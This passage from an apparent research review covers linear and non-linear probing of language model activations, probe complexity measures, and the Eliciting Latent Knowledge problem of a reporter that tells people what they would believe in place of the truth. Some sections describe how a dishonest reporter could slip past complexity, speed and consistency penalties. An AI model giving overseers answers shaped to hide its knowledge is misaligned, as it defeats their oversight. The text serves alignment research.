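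To test whether the models used the circle, they fitted a linear map from the activations to a plane in which day k lies at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). They then moved the model's point to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activation vector.

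Engels and colleagues note that the circle is non-linear only in that one direction cannot fully describe it. It lies in a flat plane, so a linear readout with two outputs can recover it. Even a single weighted sum can pick out any one day, because the days form the corners of a heptagon and a straight line can cut off any one corner. But from that plane alone it cannot pick out "Monday or Thursday", since no straight line separates those two corners from the other five. Here, limiting the readout's rank does more harm than requiring it to be linear.

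Later work upheld the circular layout but not everything Engels and colleagues inferred from it. They had reported that adding "very early" or "very late" moves a day towards its neighbour, as though the circle tracked continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving activations along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving them in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who show that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without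 using the circle in its computation, so showing that a model uses the circle requires an intervention as well as a plot.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the best example of a network using a code that linear methods miss, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They studied gated recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single vector. The networks learned to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The researchers then edited the stored vector to change particular symbols, and measured how often the network produced the intended sequence.

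| Numbers in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear edit, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit by scale | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The linear edits assume that each position in the sequence, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, has its own subspace. They almost never worked on the two smallest networks, although those networks repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly. These networks store all the symbols in the same directions but at a different scale for each position, much as 0.372 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in one number. To change the 7 to an 8 you add 0.01, but to read the 7 you must first remove the 3. The third method edits in the same way, by adding the difference between the new and old symbols'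 vectors, scaled for the position. Csordás and colleagues also checked that their linear method could work on a small network by applying it successfully to one that was trained differently.

Lee and colleagues count this as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every feature linearly. Its relevance to large language models is less clear, because the networks with 512 or more numbers per vector used a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to store features linearly when they have enough space for the task. Llama has 4,096 numbers per vector but far more than nine symbols to track, so its size alone doesn't show that it has enough space.

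A departure from linearity can also be too small to matter. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped words by part of speech so that no groups with different labels overlapped. Four of the five language models they studied needed only 17 groups for the 17 labels, but the fifth, RoBERTa-large, needed 1,487. They classify its representation as non-linear, yet a linear classifier fitted 99.97 per cent of the training data.

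### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the model represents the relevant information. Belinkov quotes early probing papers that took low accuracy to mean that the model does not represent the property. But the model may encode the property non-linearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature, as with black and white pieces in Othello. The information may also be at another layer or token, or the probe's training may have gone badly. In one of Zhou and Srikumar's tasks, the accuracy of the same kind of classifier varied by as much as 8 points between training runs.

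A probe's failure to find a property is stronger evidence that the property is absent if the probe would usually find it when present. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model represents its own deception, and that a probe would wrongly report finding this representation 5 per cent of the time if it were absent. If the probe would detect a real representation 95 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the researcher's estimate to 5 per cent. If it would detect one only 70 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 24 per cent, which is too high to justify calling the model safe.

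Nobody knows the detection rate for deception, because researchers have so few cases they can label with confidence. A negative result is more informative if they first show that the same method finds a similar property they know is present, as Csordás and colleagues did with their differently trained network. Without such a check, a linear probe's failure to find deception is weak evidence that there is none.

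### Whether the model can use the information

Defenders of simple probes can reply that the information a linear probe misses may not matter. Belinkov quotes an early paper by Adi and colleagues, which concludes that a property their classifier cannot predict is either not encoded or "not encoded in a useful way". On this view, information that only an outside program can extract is not one of the model's beliefs. If a model reads an encrypted message that it cannot decrypt, its activations may contain everything needed to recover the text, but it would be odd to say that the model knows the message's contents.

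This is a good objection to treating mutual information as belief, but it doesn't justify a limit to linear probes, because a model can use more than a linear probe can read. Each transformer layer contains a neural network with one hidden layer, and two hidden units are enough for exclusive-or:

max(0, x − y − 1) + max(0, y − x − 1)

A single layer can turn x and y into a feature that is 1 when their signs differ and 0 when they match, and a linear probe could read that feature from the next layer. Attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer, also multiplies activations together. The small recurrent networks relied on a code that could not be found with linear edits.

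A linear probe may also read information that the model does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so representing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

The objection therefore supports a different limit, which lets the readout compute about as much as the rest of the model could. This allows a fairly expressive readout for activations from an early layer, and an even more expressive one if the model writes out its reasoning, because the model runs through all its layers again for each new token.

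The reason someone wants the information also matters. In the diamond example, the people watching the cameras want to know whether the diamond is still there. A readout that computed the correct answer itself would serve them just as well, even if the predictor had never worked it out. But they could not check its answer in the cases where the footage is misleading everyone.

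## The case for measuring complexity instead of fixing a limit

Even a linear probe can be complex. On activations of width 4,096, it has 4,096 weights to adjust, often more than the number of labelled examples. Some researchers therefore set no limit in advance. Instead, they measure how complex a probe must be to reach a given accuracy, and weigh that complexity against the accuracy.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

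Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, calculated how many points a boundary with d adjustable weights can typically separate, and got 2d. The calculation rests on a function-counting theorem. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to label the points true or false. A linear probe with no offset, whose boundary passes through the origin, can produce exactly

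C(N, d) = 2 · [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

of them, where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the first N points passes through the new point, nudging it to either side gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. If no such boundary does, the new point can take only one label. A boundary that must pass through the new point has one fewer dimension to move in, so C(N, d−1) labellings double, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). Repeating this step from a single point gives the formula.

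An offset acts as one extra dimension, so d is 3 for the four points in the exclusive-or example. The formula then gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. No linear probe can produce the other two, which are exclusive-or and its reverse.

For activations of width 4,096, the sum includes every term as long as there are at most 4,096 points. It then equals 2^(N−1), so C(N, d) is 2^N and a linear probe can produce every labelling. At 8,192 points, the sum includes exactly half of the terms, which by symmetry add up to half of the total, so a linear probe can produce half of all labellings. The share drops abruptly around that point, from more than 99.99 per cent with 5 per cent fewer points to less than 0.001 per cent with 5 per cent more.

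Many probes are trained well below this threshold. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses 444 coding tasks to train and test a probe that predicts whether a model's code will be correct. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe trained on 2,625 examples with 5,376 numbers each. Perfect training accuracy on datasets this small therefore shows nothing. Lee and colleagues' definition of linear representation is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that suitable weights exist, and on a small enough dataset they always do. The part-of-speech probes on ELMo were far above the threshold, with about 950,000 training words and 1,024 numbers for each.

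Di Cicco's probe still reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, which seems surprising given Cover's theorem. Cover's earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels would classify it as true and others as false. When the labels are random, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set exceeds 2d points, and at 3d, or 12,288 points here, about half still are. But Cover did not account for two things that help real probes. Examples of the same category tend to lie close together, and training algorithms tend to put the boundary midway between the categories. A probe trained on a few hundred statements generalises because of the data and the training method, and the restriction to linear functions contributes little.

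### Tighter limits on linear probes

A penalty on large weights steers a probe away from tiny differences, which are often accidents of the training set. If true and false statements differ by 1 along one direction and by only 0.01 along another, a probe needs a weight of 1 on the first direction or 100 on the second to separate their scores by 1. If the penalty is the square of the weight, it is 1 for the first direction and 10,000 for the second. The penalty would also steer the probe away from truth if the model encoded truth faintly.

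In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed the positions of points in a square through a network with random weights. A linear probe recovered the positions almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The network had learned nothing, but it produced so many random combinations of its input that some weighted sum of them came close to the right answer. When they trained the network together with its linear readout, the readout was perfect with or without a weight penalty. But the positions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the network's features with the penalty and 78 per cent without it, so a perfect linear readout is compatible with very different representations. The penalty changed what the network learned, which it cannot do when a researcher probes a finished model.

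For a single true/false probe, a researcher can get an effect similar to a rank limit by first reducing the activations to their k main directions of variation. Cover's count then uses k in place of 4,096. With 50 directions, a linear probe can produce half of all labellings of 100 points, but almost none of the labellings of 1,000. Sharing weights between outputs can also limit probes that have many of them. A linear probe that reads all 64 squares of the board from an Othello model has 98,304 weights. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds each square's weights from shared parts, and reaches about the same accuracy, 99 per cent, with 57.5 per cent as many weights.

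The difference of means has the same number of weights as any other linear probe but cannot adjust them to fit individual examples. It still memorises a little, because each training example shifts its category's average towards itself. For 4,096 points spread evenly in every direction, a difference of means would get about 84 per cent of random labels right on the training set, while logistic regression could get them all right.

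Linear probes of the same size can differ greatly in how much they memorise. A limit on the function class does not distinguish between them, which is a reason to measure complexity more finely.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn probing into a problem of sending messages. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives each correct label y the probability p(y | h), she can send all the labels in

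−Σ log₂ p(y | h)

bits, which is the error that probe training already minimises. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also include whatever he needs to reconstruct it. A large probe that fits the labels perfectly may cost more to send than it saves.

The most direct method is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe and then the labels. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half true and half false. Sending them without a probe would take 1,000 bits. Bob can compute the main directions of variation from the activations. Alice's small probe reads 20 of these directions and her larger probe reads 75, with 8 bits for each weight.

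| | Small probe | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Bits for the probe | 160 | 600 |
| Bits for the labels | 286 | 141 |
| Total | 446 | 741 |

If the small probe gives each of its answers a probability of 0.95, a label takes 0.074 bits to encode when the answer is correct and 4.32 bits when it is wrong. With 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, the labels take 286 bits. The small probe gives the shorter message overall, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the larger one. But the larger probe uses about 0.145 fewer bits per label, so after roughly 3,000 labels this saving exceeds its extra 440 bits and its message becomes the shorter one.

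A probe that reads the full activations would score badly under this scheme. At 16 bits per weight, its 4,096 weights take 65,536 bits to encode, far more than the 1,000 bits needed to encode the labels directly. Voita and Titov use two codes that avoid this overhead.

The **variational code** sends each weight only as precisely as needed. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any training. Training then gives every weight its own distribution instead of a single value. The code length for the probe is the divergence between these distributions and the prior, and the code length for the labels is the average over probes drawn from them. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior takes no bits. With a bell-shaped prior, narrowing a weight's distribution to a tenth of the prior's width without moving its centre takes about 2.6 bits.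 Training minimises the total length, so it uses bits on a weight only when that saves at least as many on the labels.

The **online code** never sends the weights at all:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its random starting point and its training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on those labels. They get identical probes, because they have the same data and the same procedure.
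4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block of labels, which brings the total to 0.2 per cent.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels.

The online code's total length is short if the probe learns quickly, because most of the labels are then encoded after the probe has become accurate. Even a large probe can have a short code if it needs few examples. A researcher can estimate the probe's complexity in bits by taking the total and subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe, trained on all the data.

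The online code also deals with the problem that Cover's theorem raises, because each block is held-out data for the probe that encodes it. A linear probe can fit 4,000 coin-toss labels perfectly, but this doesn't help it predict the next block, which still takes at least one bit per label to encode on average.

### Results on the control tasks

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's real part-of-speech tags and on their control task, in which each word has a random label. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the kind of probe that memorises most easily. Each cell gives the result for the real tags first, then the result for the random labels. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

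| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5.1 million bits. At layer 0, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels still took far more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated the test at this layer with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

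The variational code also removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save. At layer 2 of the model, it kept 75 and 41 of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 308 and 481 for the random labels. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable probe size by trying several.

Accuracy did not give a reliable ranking of the layers. With one random seed, layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 (97.48 per cent against 97.31), but with another it scored lower (97.38 against 97.48). The description lengths of the two layers stayed well apart. This stability is one reason researchers still use description-length probing. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings.

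The two codes don't always rank models the same way. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers were random, on seven linguistic tasks. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code at layer 2 was shorter for the trained model (55 thousand bits) than for the random one (65 thousand). The variational code was slightly longer for the trained model (56.8 thousand bits) than for the random one (54.3 thousand). *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) cites Blier and Ollivier's finding that variational codes often overstate the description length and that online codes come closer to the true value.

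Description length measures memorisation well but, like selectivity, gives little protection against a readout that computes a simple rule such as negation, or that tracks something correlated with truth.

### Pareto probing

In the example with 1,000 labels, the better probe depends on how many labels there are, and a single total doesn't show this. In Pareto Probing, Pimentel and colleagues propose reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity. A probe is on this curve, which they call the Pareto frontier, if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Both probes in the example would be on it. To compare models with one number, they use the area under the curve up to some maximum complexity, but they recommend always showing the curve as well. The same trade-off between accuracy and complexity arises for alignment maps, which match a network's activations to the variables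 of a proposed algorithm.

They measured complexity in several ways. For linear probes, they used either the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, which measures the matrix's overall size. They added the nuclear norm to the training error as a penalty. For a true/false probe, which has a single row of weights, the nuclear norm is the length of the weight vector. For each combination of language, model and task, they trained 50 probes with different penalty strengths and 50 with different ranks.

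"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) compares the complexity of neural network probes of different shapes by shuffling the labels and recording how many each probe can fit on its training data. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's method, it shuffles the labels of individual occurrences, so "dog" can have several labels, and it doesn't test on new sentences. This works when there are far more examples than weights. With 1,000 statements and activations of width 4,096, it would reveal very little about which probe is more complex, because a linear probe can already fit every shuffled label and a larger network can't do better.

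The curves show the problem with looking only for simple probes. One baseline gives every word its own code, with no information about meaning or context. When Pimentel and colleagues kept the nuclear norm small, probes on this baseline identified parts of speech more accurately than probes on BERT in all five languages. Judged by those probes alone, a list of words would appear to encode more grammar than BERT, which is absurd. The task depends mostly on knowing the word, and looking up each word's usual tag is already 86 per cent accurate in English.

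BERT's advantage appeared on a harder task, predicting the complete grammatical tree of a sentence, so a good complexity measure doesn't make up for a task that is too easy. In English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the separate codes, but in Marathi BERT was still slightly behind fastText, at 0.25 against 0.27.

### Simplicity depends on the language

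The main objection to all these measures is that they depend on a choice the researcher makes. Pimentel and colleagues raise this objection to description length. In a two-part or variational code, the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends on the prior, and they point out that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour particular probes. If Alice and Bob agree on a prior that gives one specific network with four million weights a probability of one half, they can describe that network in a single bit.

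Less contrived choices also affect measured complexity. Under a prior that favours weights of exactly zero, such as the one in Voita and Titov's variational code, a probe that reads one number from the activations has very low measured complexity. If the researcher rotates the activation space first, the same probe may need all 4,096 weights, which raises its measured complexity without changing any of its answers. Rescaling the activations also changes weight penalties. If one activation becomes 100 times larger, a probe can read it with a weight 100 times smaller, which reduces a squared penalty on that weight by a factor of 10,000.

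Kolmogorov complexity is the classic attempt to define simplicity without such choices. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a number c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for U in V. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in U makes that program work in V, so the shortest program in V is longer than the shortest in U by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in reverse, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

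A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object that takes a billion bits to describe, but Alice's probes take only 160 and 600 bits. A language with a built-in command for the larger probe could describe that probe in ten bits, making it the simpler of the two. The theorem permits this as long as c is at least 590. It guarantees the order of two readouts only if their complexities differ by more than 2c, which few people would expect of two small probes. Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general, so in practice researchers have to use a code like Voita and Titov's, which has its own built-in choices.

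### How much the choice matters

A fixed limit has the same problem, because it also depends on a choice of language. A researcher who insists on linear probes has chosen a language that treats every weighted sum as equally simple. A linear probe can compute exclusive-or if the researcher adds the product x · y to its inputs. Cover's result still applies, because it depends on the number of adjustable weights and doesn't require the boundary to be flat in the original space. At width 4,096, a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and all products of two activations, plus an offset, has about 8.4 million weights. It is linear in those inputs and can typically separate twice that many points.

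Some measures depend less on arbitrary choices than others. The online code needs no prior over weights, and Pimentel and colleagues note that it can compare probes of entirely different kinds. Its result still depends on the training procedure, since a network that learns a rule quickly with one optimiser may learn it slowly with another. But researchers can fix the procedure before they see any results, use it for every comparison, and then check whether the conclusion holds with a different one.

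Voita and Titov's main result still holds. At layer 1, the random labels take 385,000 more bits than the real tags with the variational code and 419,000 more with the online code. Only a very strange description language would reverse a difference that large. More data also helps when two readouts have different error rates. Alice's larger probe saves 0.145 bits per label, so it would make up for an extra 1,000 bits of description after about 6,900 more labels.

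That remedy fails when two readouts agree on every label the researcher can collect. The code length of the labels is then the same under both readouts, however much data there is, so the comparison depends only on the length of each readout's description. In the diamond example, the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every such label.

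## The argument that the simplest readout may not be the honest one

When the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every label, a preference for simple readouts will select whichever is simpler. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues argue that the human simulator could be simpler if the model is large enough. They then try several other restrictions on the readout and describe a situation in which each might fail.

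### The vault and its two reporters

The predictor in their example forecasts the camera footage from a vault whose machinery an AI system operates to protect a diamond. People can't follow the system's more complicated plans, so they train a reporter, a readout that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. (A reliable reporter could also help define an AI system's goals.)

To specify what each reporter computes, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with rules for how each one's probability depends on certain others. Inference means using the observed variables to work out the probable values of the unobserved ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The people's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location,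 with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

The direct translator computes the people's variables from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the people's descriptions fits that point. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It then does inference in the people's net, so it answers as a person would after watching the footage.

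People label only scenarios they understand, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, so both reporters fit every label. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce them and the direct translator would not. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, since they think careful labelling could make mistakes rare enough. If training needs 10,000 examples and the error rate is well below one in 10,000, the labels would probably contain no mistakes.

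More difficult examples help only up to a point. Someone could tamper with the camera in a way other people would miss, then label the example herself. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would label it wrongly. But if there are a hundred software flaws she could have exploited, a simulator of a viewer who checks for all hundred would label it correctly. AI assistants could teach people to recognise more kinds of tampering, but a simulator could imitate people with assistants too. That simulator would fail only on tampering that even people with assistants don't understand, and nobody can label those cases.

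*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This requires the model to extrapolate beyond every evaluator in its training data. The training labels can't determine whether it will extrapolate by reporting the truth or by predicting what a slightly better-informed person would say.

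Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, though such a strategy might produce one by luck. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback on questions about sunshine can depend only on what they infer from the other measurements. The theorem does not rule out strategies that take into account how a system computes its answers, as a limit on complexity is meant to do.

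### Penalising complexity

Christiano and colleagues consider training the reporter to minimise

error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

where the penalty depends on the reporter's structure and λ sets its strength. Both reporters have the same error, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. They reject a penalty as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it favours the human simulator, because they want a method that will keep working however capable AI systems become.

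"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers penalizing the reporter for complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate to one another. A direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables, which sounds simpler. Its advantage should be greatest when the reporter answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamond is, because the translator then needs just a few definitions while the simulator still needs most of the human model.

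But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns persist and move, such as the glider, which has five live cells and travels diagonally.

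Suppose the predictor represents every cell, while the people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. The human simulator stores how the objects behave, for example that one kind moves diagonally, so its length grows more slowly.

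The numbers in this table are invented. There are five kinds of object, and the translator uses one bit for each cell in each pattern. The simulator uses 5,000 + 100√n bits, where n is the number of cells in an object.

| Cells per object | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,162 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 105,000 |

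Above about 1,860 cells per object, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator. A fixed limit could then exclude the direct translator and allow the human simulator, as a limit of 20,000 bits would at 10,000 cells. Choosing a different description language would at best postpone this problem, because the gap keeps growing as the number of cells increases.

Christiano and colleagues admit that a translator's complexity couldn't grow forever in this way, since the physical world is finitely complex. They think other differences between a model's concepts and people's could have the same effect.

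A linear probe is far too small to contain a model of human reasoning. But if the predictor already represents what people will believe, as a predictor of human behaviour probably would, the probe could act as a human simulator by reading that representation. A complexity limit can prevent a readout from simulating people by itself, but not from using a simulation inside the predictor.

### Penalising computation time

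A human simulator has to do inference in the people's net to answer any question, while a direct translator might just look up the answer. A penalty on computation time could therefore favour the translator. But a large predictor can reverse this advantage. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on many of them, looking it up is slow.

The translator's one lasting advantage is that it can reuse the difficult inference the predictor has already done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator has to read a billion variables to answer a question. The penalty favours the simulator if it can work out the same answer in a million steps, but favours the translator if the question is so difficult that the simulator needs a trillion.

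Researchers would therefore need training questions that people can label correctly and that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's activations. It is unclear whether enough such questions exist. For example, both reporters might fail on a question about an encrypted message on the camera. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the one for complexity, and they couldn't rule out a dataset that would make the penalty work.

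Checking the reporter's answers for consistency could slow the simulator further. Suppose that when a plan repeatedly accesses a certain part of the computer's memory, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 49 per cent chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The predictor represents both possibilities, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People notice the memory accesses but don't know that they matter, and they think a successful defence and camera tampering are equally likely, at 1 per cent each.

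When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator therefore treats the two explanations as equally likely. Over all such plans, it reports tampering about 25 per cent of the time and a successful defence about 25 per cent, but almost never both. If the two events were independent, it would report both about 6 per cent of the time. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a direct translator, so researchers could penalise the pattern.

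A dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers to hide the pattern. That would take extra computation, and Christiano and colleagues could not establish whether it would still be faster than direct translation. They add that honesty need not be the fastest strategy, because if the fastest reporter used direct translation as one of its steps, researchers might be able to extract that step.

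### Restricting what the reporter reads

The predictor computes what will happen in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last, while a direct translator can use earlier activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter for the computation the predictor needs to produce the activations the reporter reads. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

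Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture later tears. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has represented it. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the picture will tear.

This penalty fails when the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. For example, a robber might first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then steal the real one only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the predictor may not have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already compute that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter can therefore stop earlier than an honest one by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

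The next penalty increases with the number of predictors a reporter works with. A direct translator fits one particular predictor. For example, it might determine whether there is a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense if someone rearranged the predictor. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many predictors. But it could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and answering nonsensically if they are wrong. It would have to store a description of the right predictor, which may be short even if the predictor is huge, just as a few physical laws can govern an enormous number of atoms.

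In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. Several added further restrictions on the reporter:

- **Continuity.** Suppose a robber repeatedly steals the diamond and puts up a screen showing it still in place, each time twice as fast as before. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then suddenly says that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator's answers barely change. A penalty could discourage large changes in the answer when the predictor's activations change only slightly. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, a small change such as inserting "not" can reverse the truth. An honest reporter then has to change its answer abruptly too.

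- **Reading few activations.** A reporter that can read only a fixed, small set of activations may be unable to answer honestly, because the predictor may store a given fact in different places on different occasions. If the reporter can choose what to read each time, it may need fewer activations to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true. Giving it a random selection doesn't help if human simulators need far fewer activations than direct translators, since almost any selection large enough for translation would also allow simulation.

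- **Compressing the predictor's state.** Another model could summarise the predictor's activations so that the reporter can answer questions but can't reconstruct the footage. A human simulator wouldn't be able to work from such a summary. But the model that writes the summary could do the human simulation itself and pass on only the resulting answers. This could produce a shorter summary than an honest one, because it discards everything in the predictor that people wouldn't understand. The Center was unsure whether any model could do this efficiently, since the most direct method requires listing every possible world.

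Truth probes that read one token at one layer use only a small, fixed set of activations. They work on statements about cities because language models tend to store the relevant information at the end of the statement. But Christiano and colleagues' predictor need not store its information in a place that is so easy to read.

### Whether the worst case will arise

These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but not how often it would. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the contest, says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". It also lists the assumptions behind them: the predictor's concepts can differ from people's by any amount, translating between the two can take any amount of computation, and the human simulator's inference stays easy. A real model might not satisfy any of these assumptions.

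Christiano and colleagues already thought in 2021 that language models might reason mostly with human concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect this. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure favours certain concepts, so many different learning systems will arrive at the same ones. For example, a tree contains a huge number of molecules, but only a few facts about it, such as its position and height, help predict anything far away. A system with limited resources would do well to represent those facts and ignore the rest, as people do.

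If the hypothesis holds for diamonds and cameras, the direct translator could stay short no matter how large the predictor became, because it would only need to find where the predictor represents each concept. The linear truth probes on Llama are a small example, since they are surely far shorter than any working model of human reasoning. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses the case where a linear map translates the model's concepts into the human's. Varied enough examples that people understand can resolve the remaining ambiguity there.

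The evidence from truth probes is about facts that people already understand, which are the ones a model is most likely to represent as people do. Christiano and colleagues worry more about reasoning unlike anything people have words for. They don't think it very likely that a model would think purely in terms of atoms, but they expect its concepts could differ from people's in messier ways. The natural abstraction hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that the honest readout is the simplest, because "what people believe about the diamond" may be as natural a concept as "where the diamond is".

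Christiano has also suggested a limit on how complex the direct translator could be. He was replying to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who had argued that the problem is intractable if the translator can be arbitrarily complex. If a predictor counts as knowing only what it uses to make its predictions, the translator should need to be no more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus whatever it needs to understand people's questions.

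This limit might make a translator possible to find, but it doesn't ensure that the translator is simpler than the human simulator. Even if the translator is only 0.1 per cent as complex as the predictor, its complexity grows with the predictor's. As a hypothetical example, a human simulator of a billion bits would be simpler than the translator once the predictor exceeded a trillion bits.

The limit also depends on a narrow definition of knowledge, by which the predictor knows only what it uses to make its predictions. After a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, what happens behind the screen may not affect the footage, so the predictor could make perfect predictions without using the diamond's location. It then wouldn't count as knowing where the diamond was even if its activations encoded the location, but people would still want to be told.

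The human simulator may also grow more complex as the predictor gets larger. By the end of Christiano and colleagues' argument, it imitates people with the best AI assistance the training budget allows, and a larger predictor usually comes with a larger budget. But there may be a limit to how complex people's understanding can become, even with help. It seems easier to keep finding questions that take longer to answer, which is one reason Christiano emphasizes computation time more than complexity.

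### Tests on trained models

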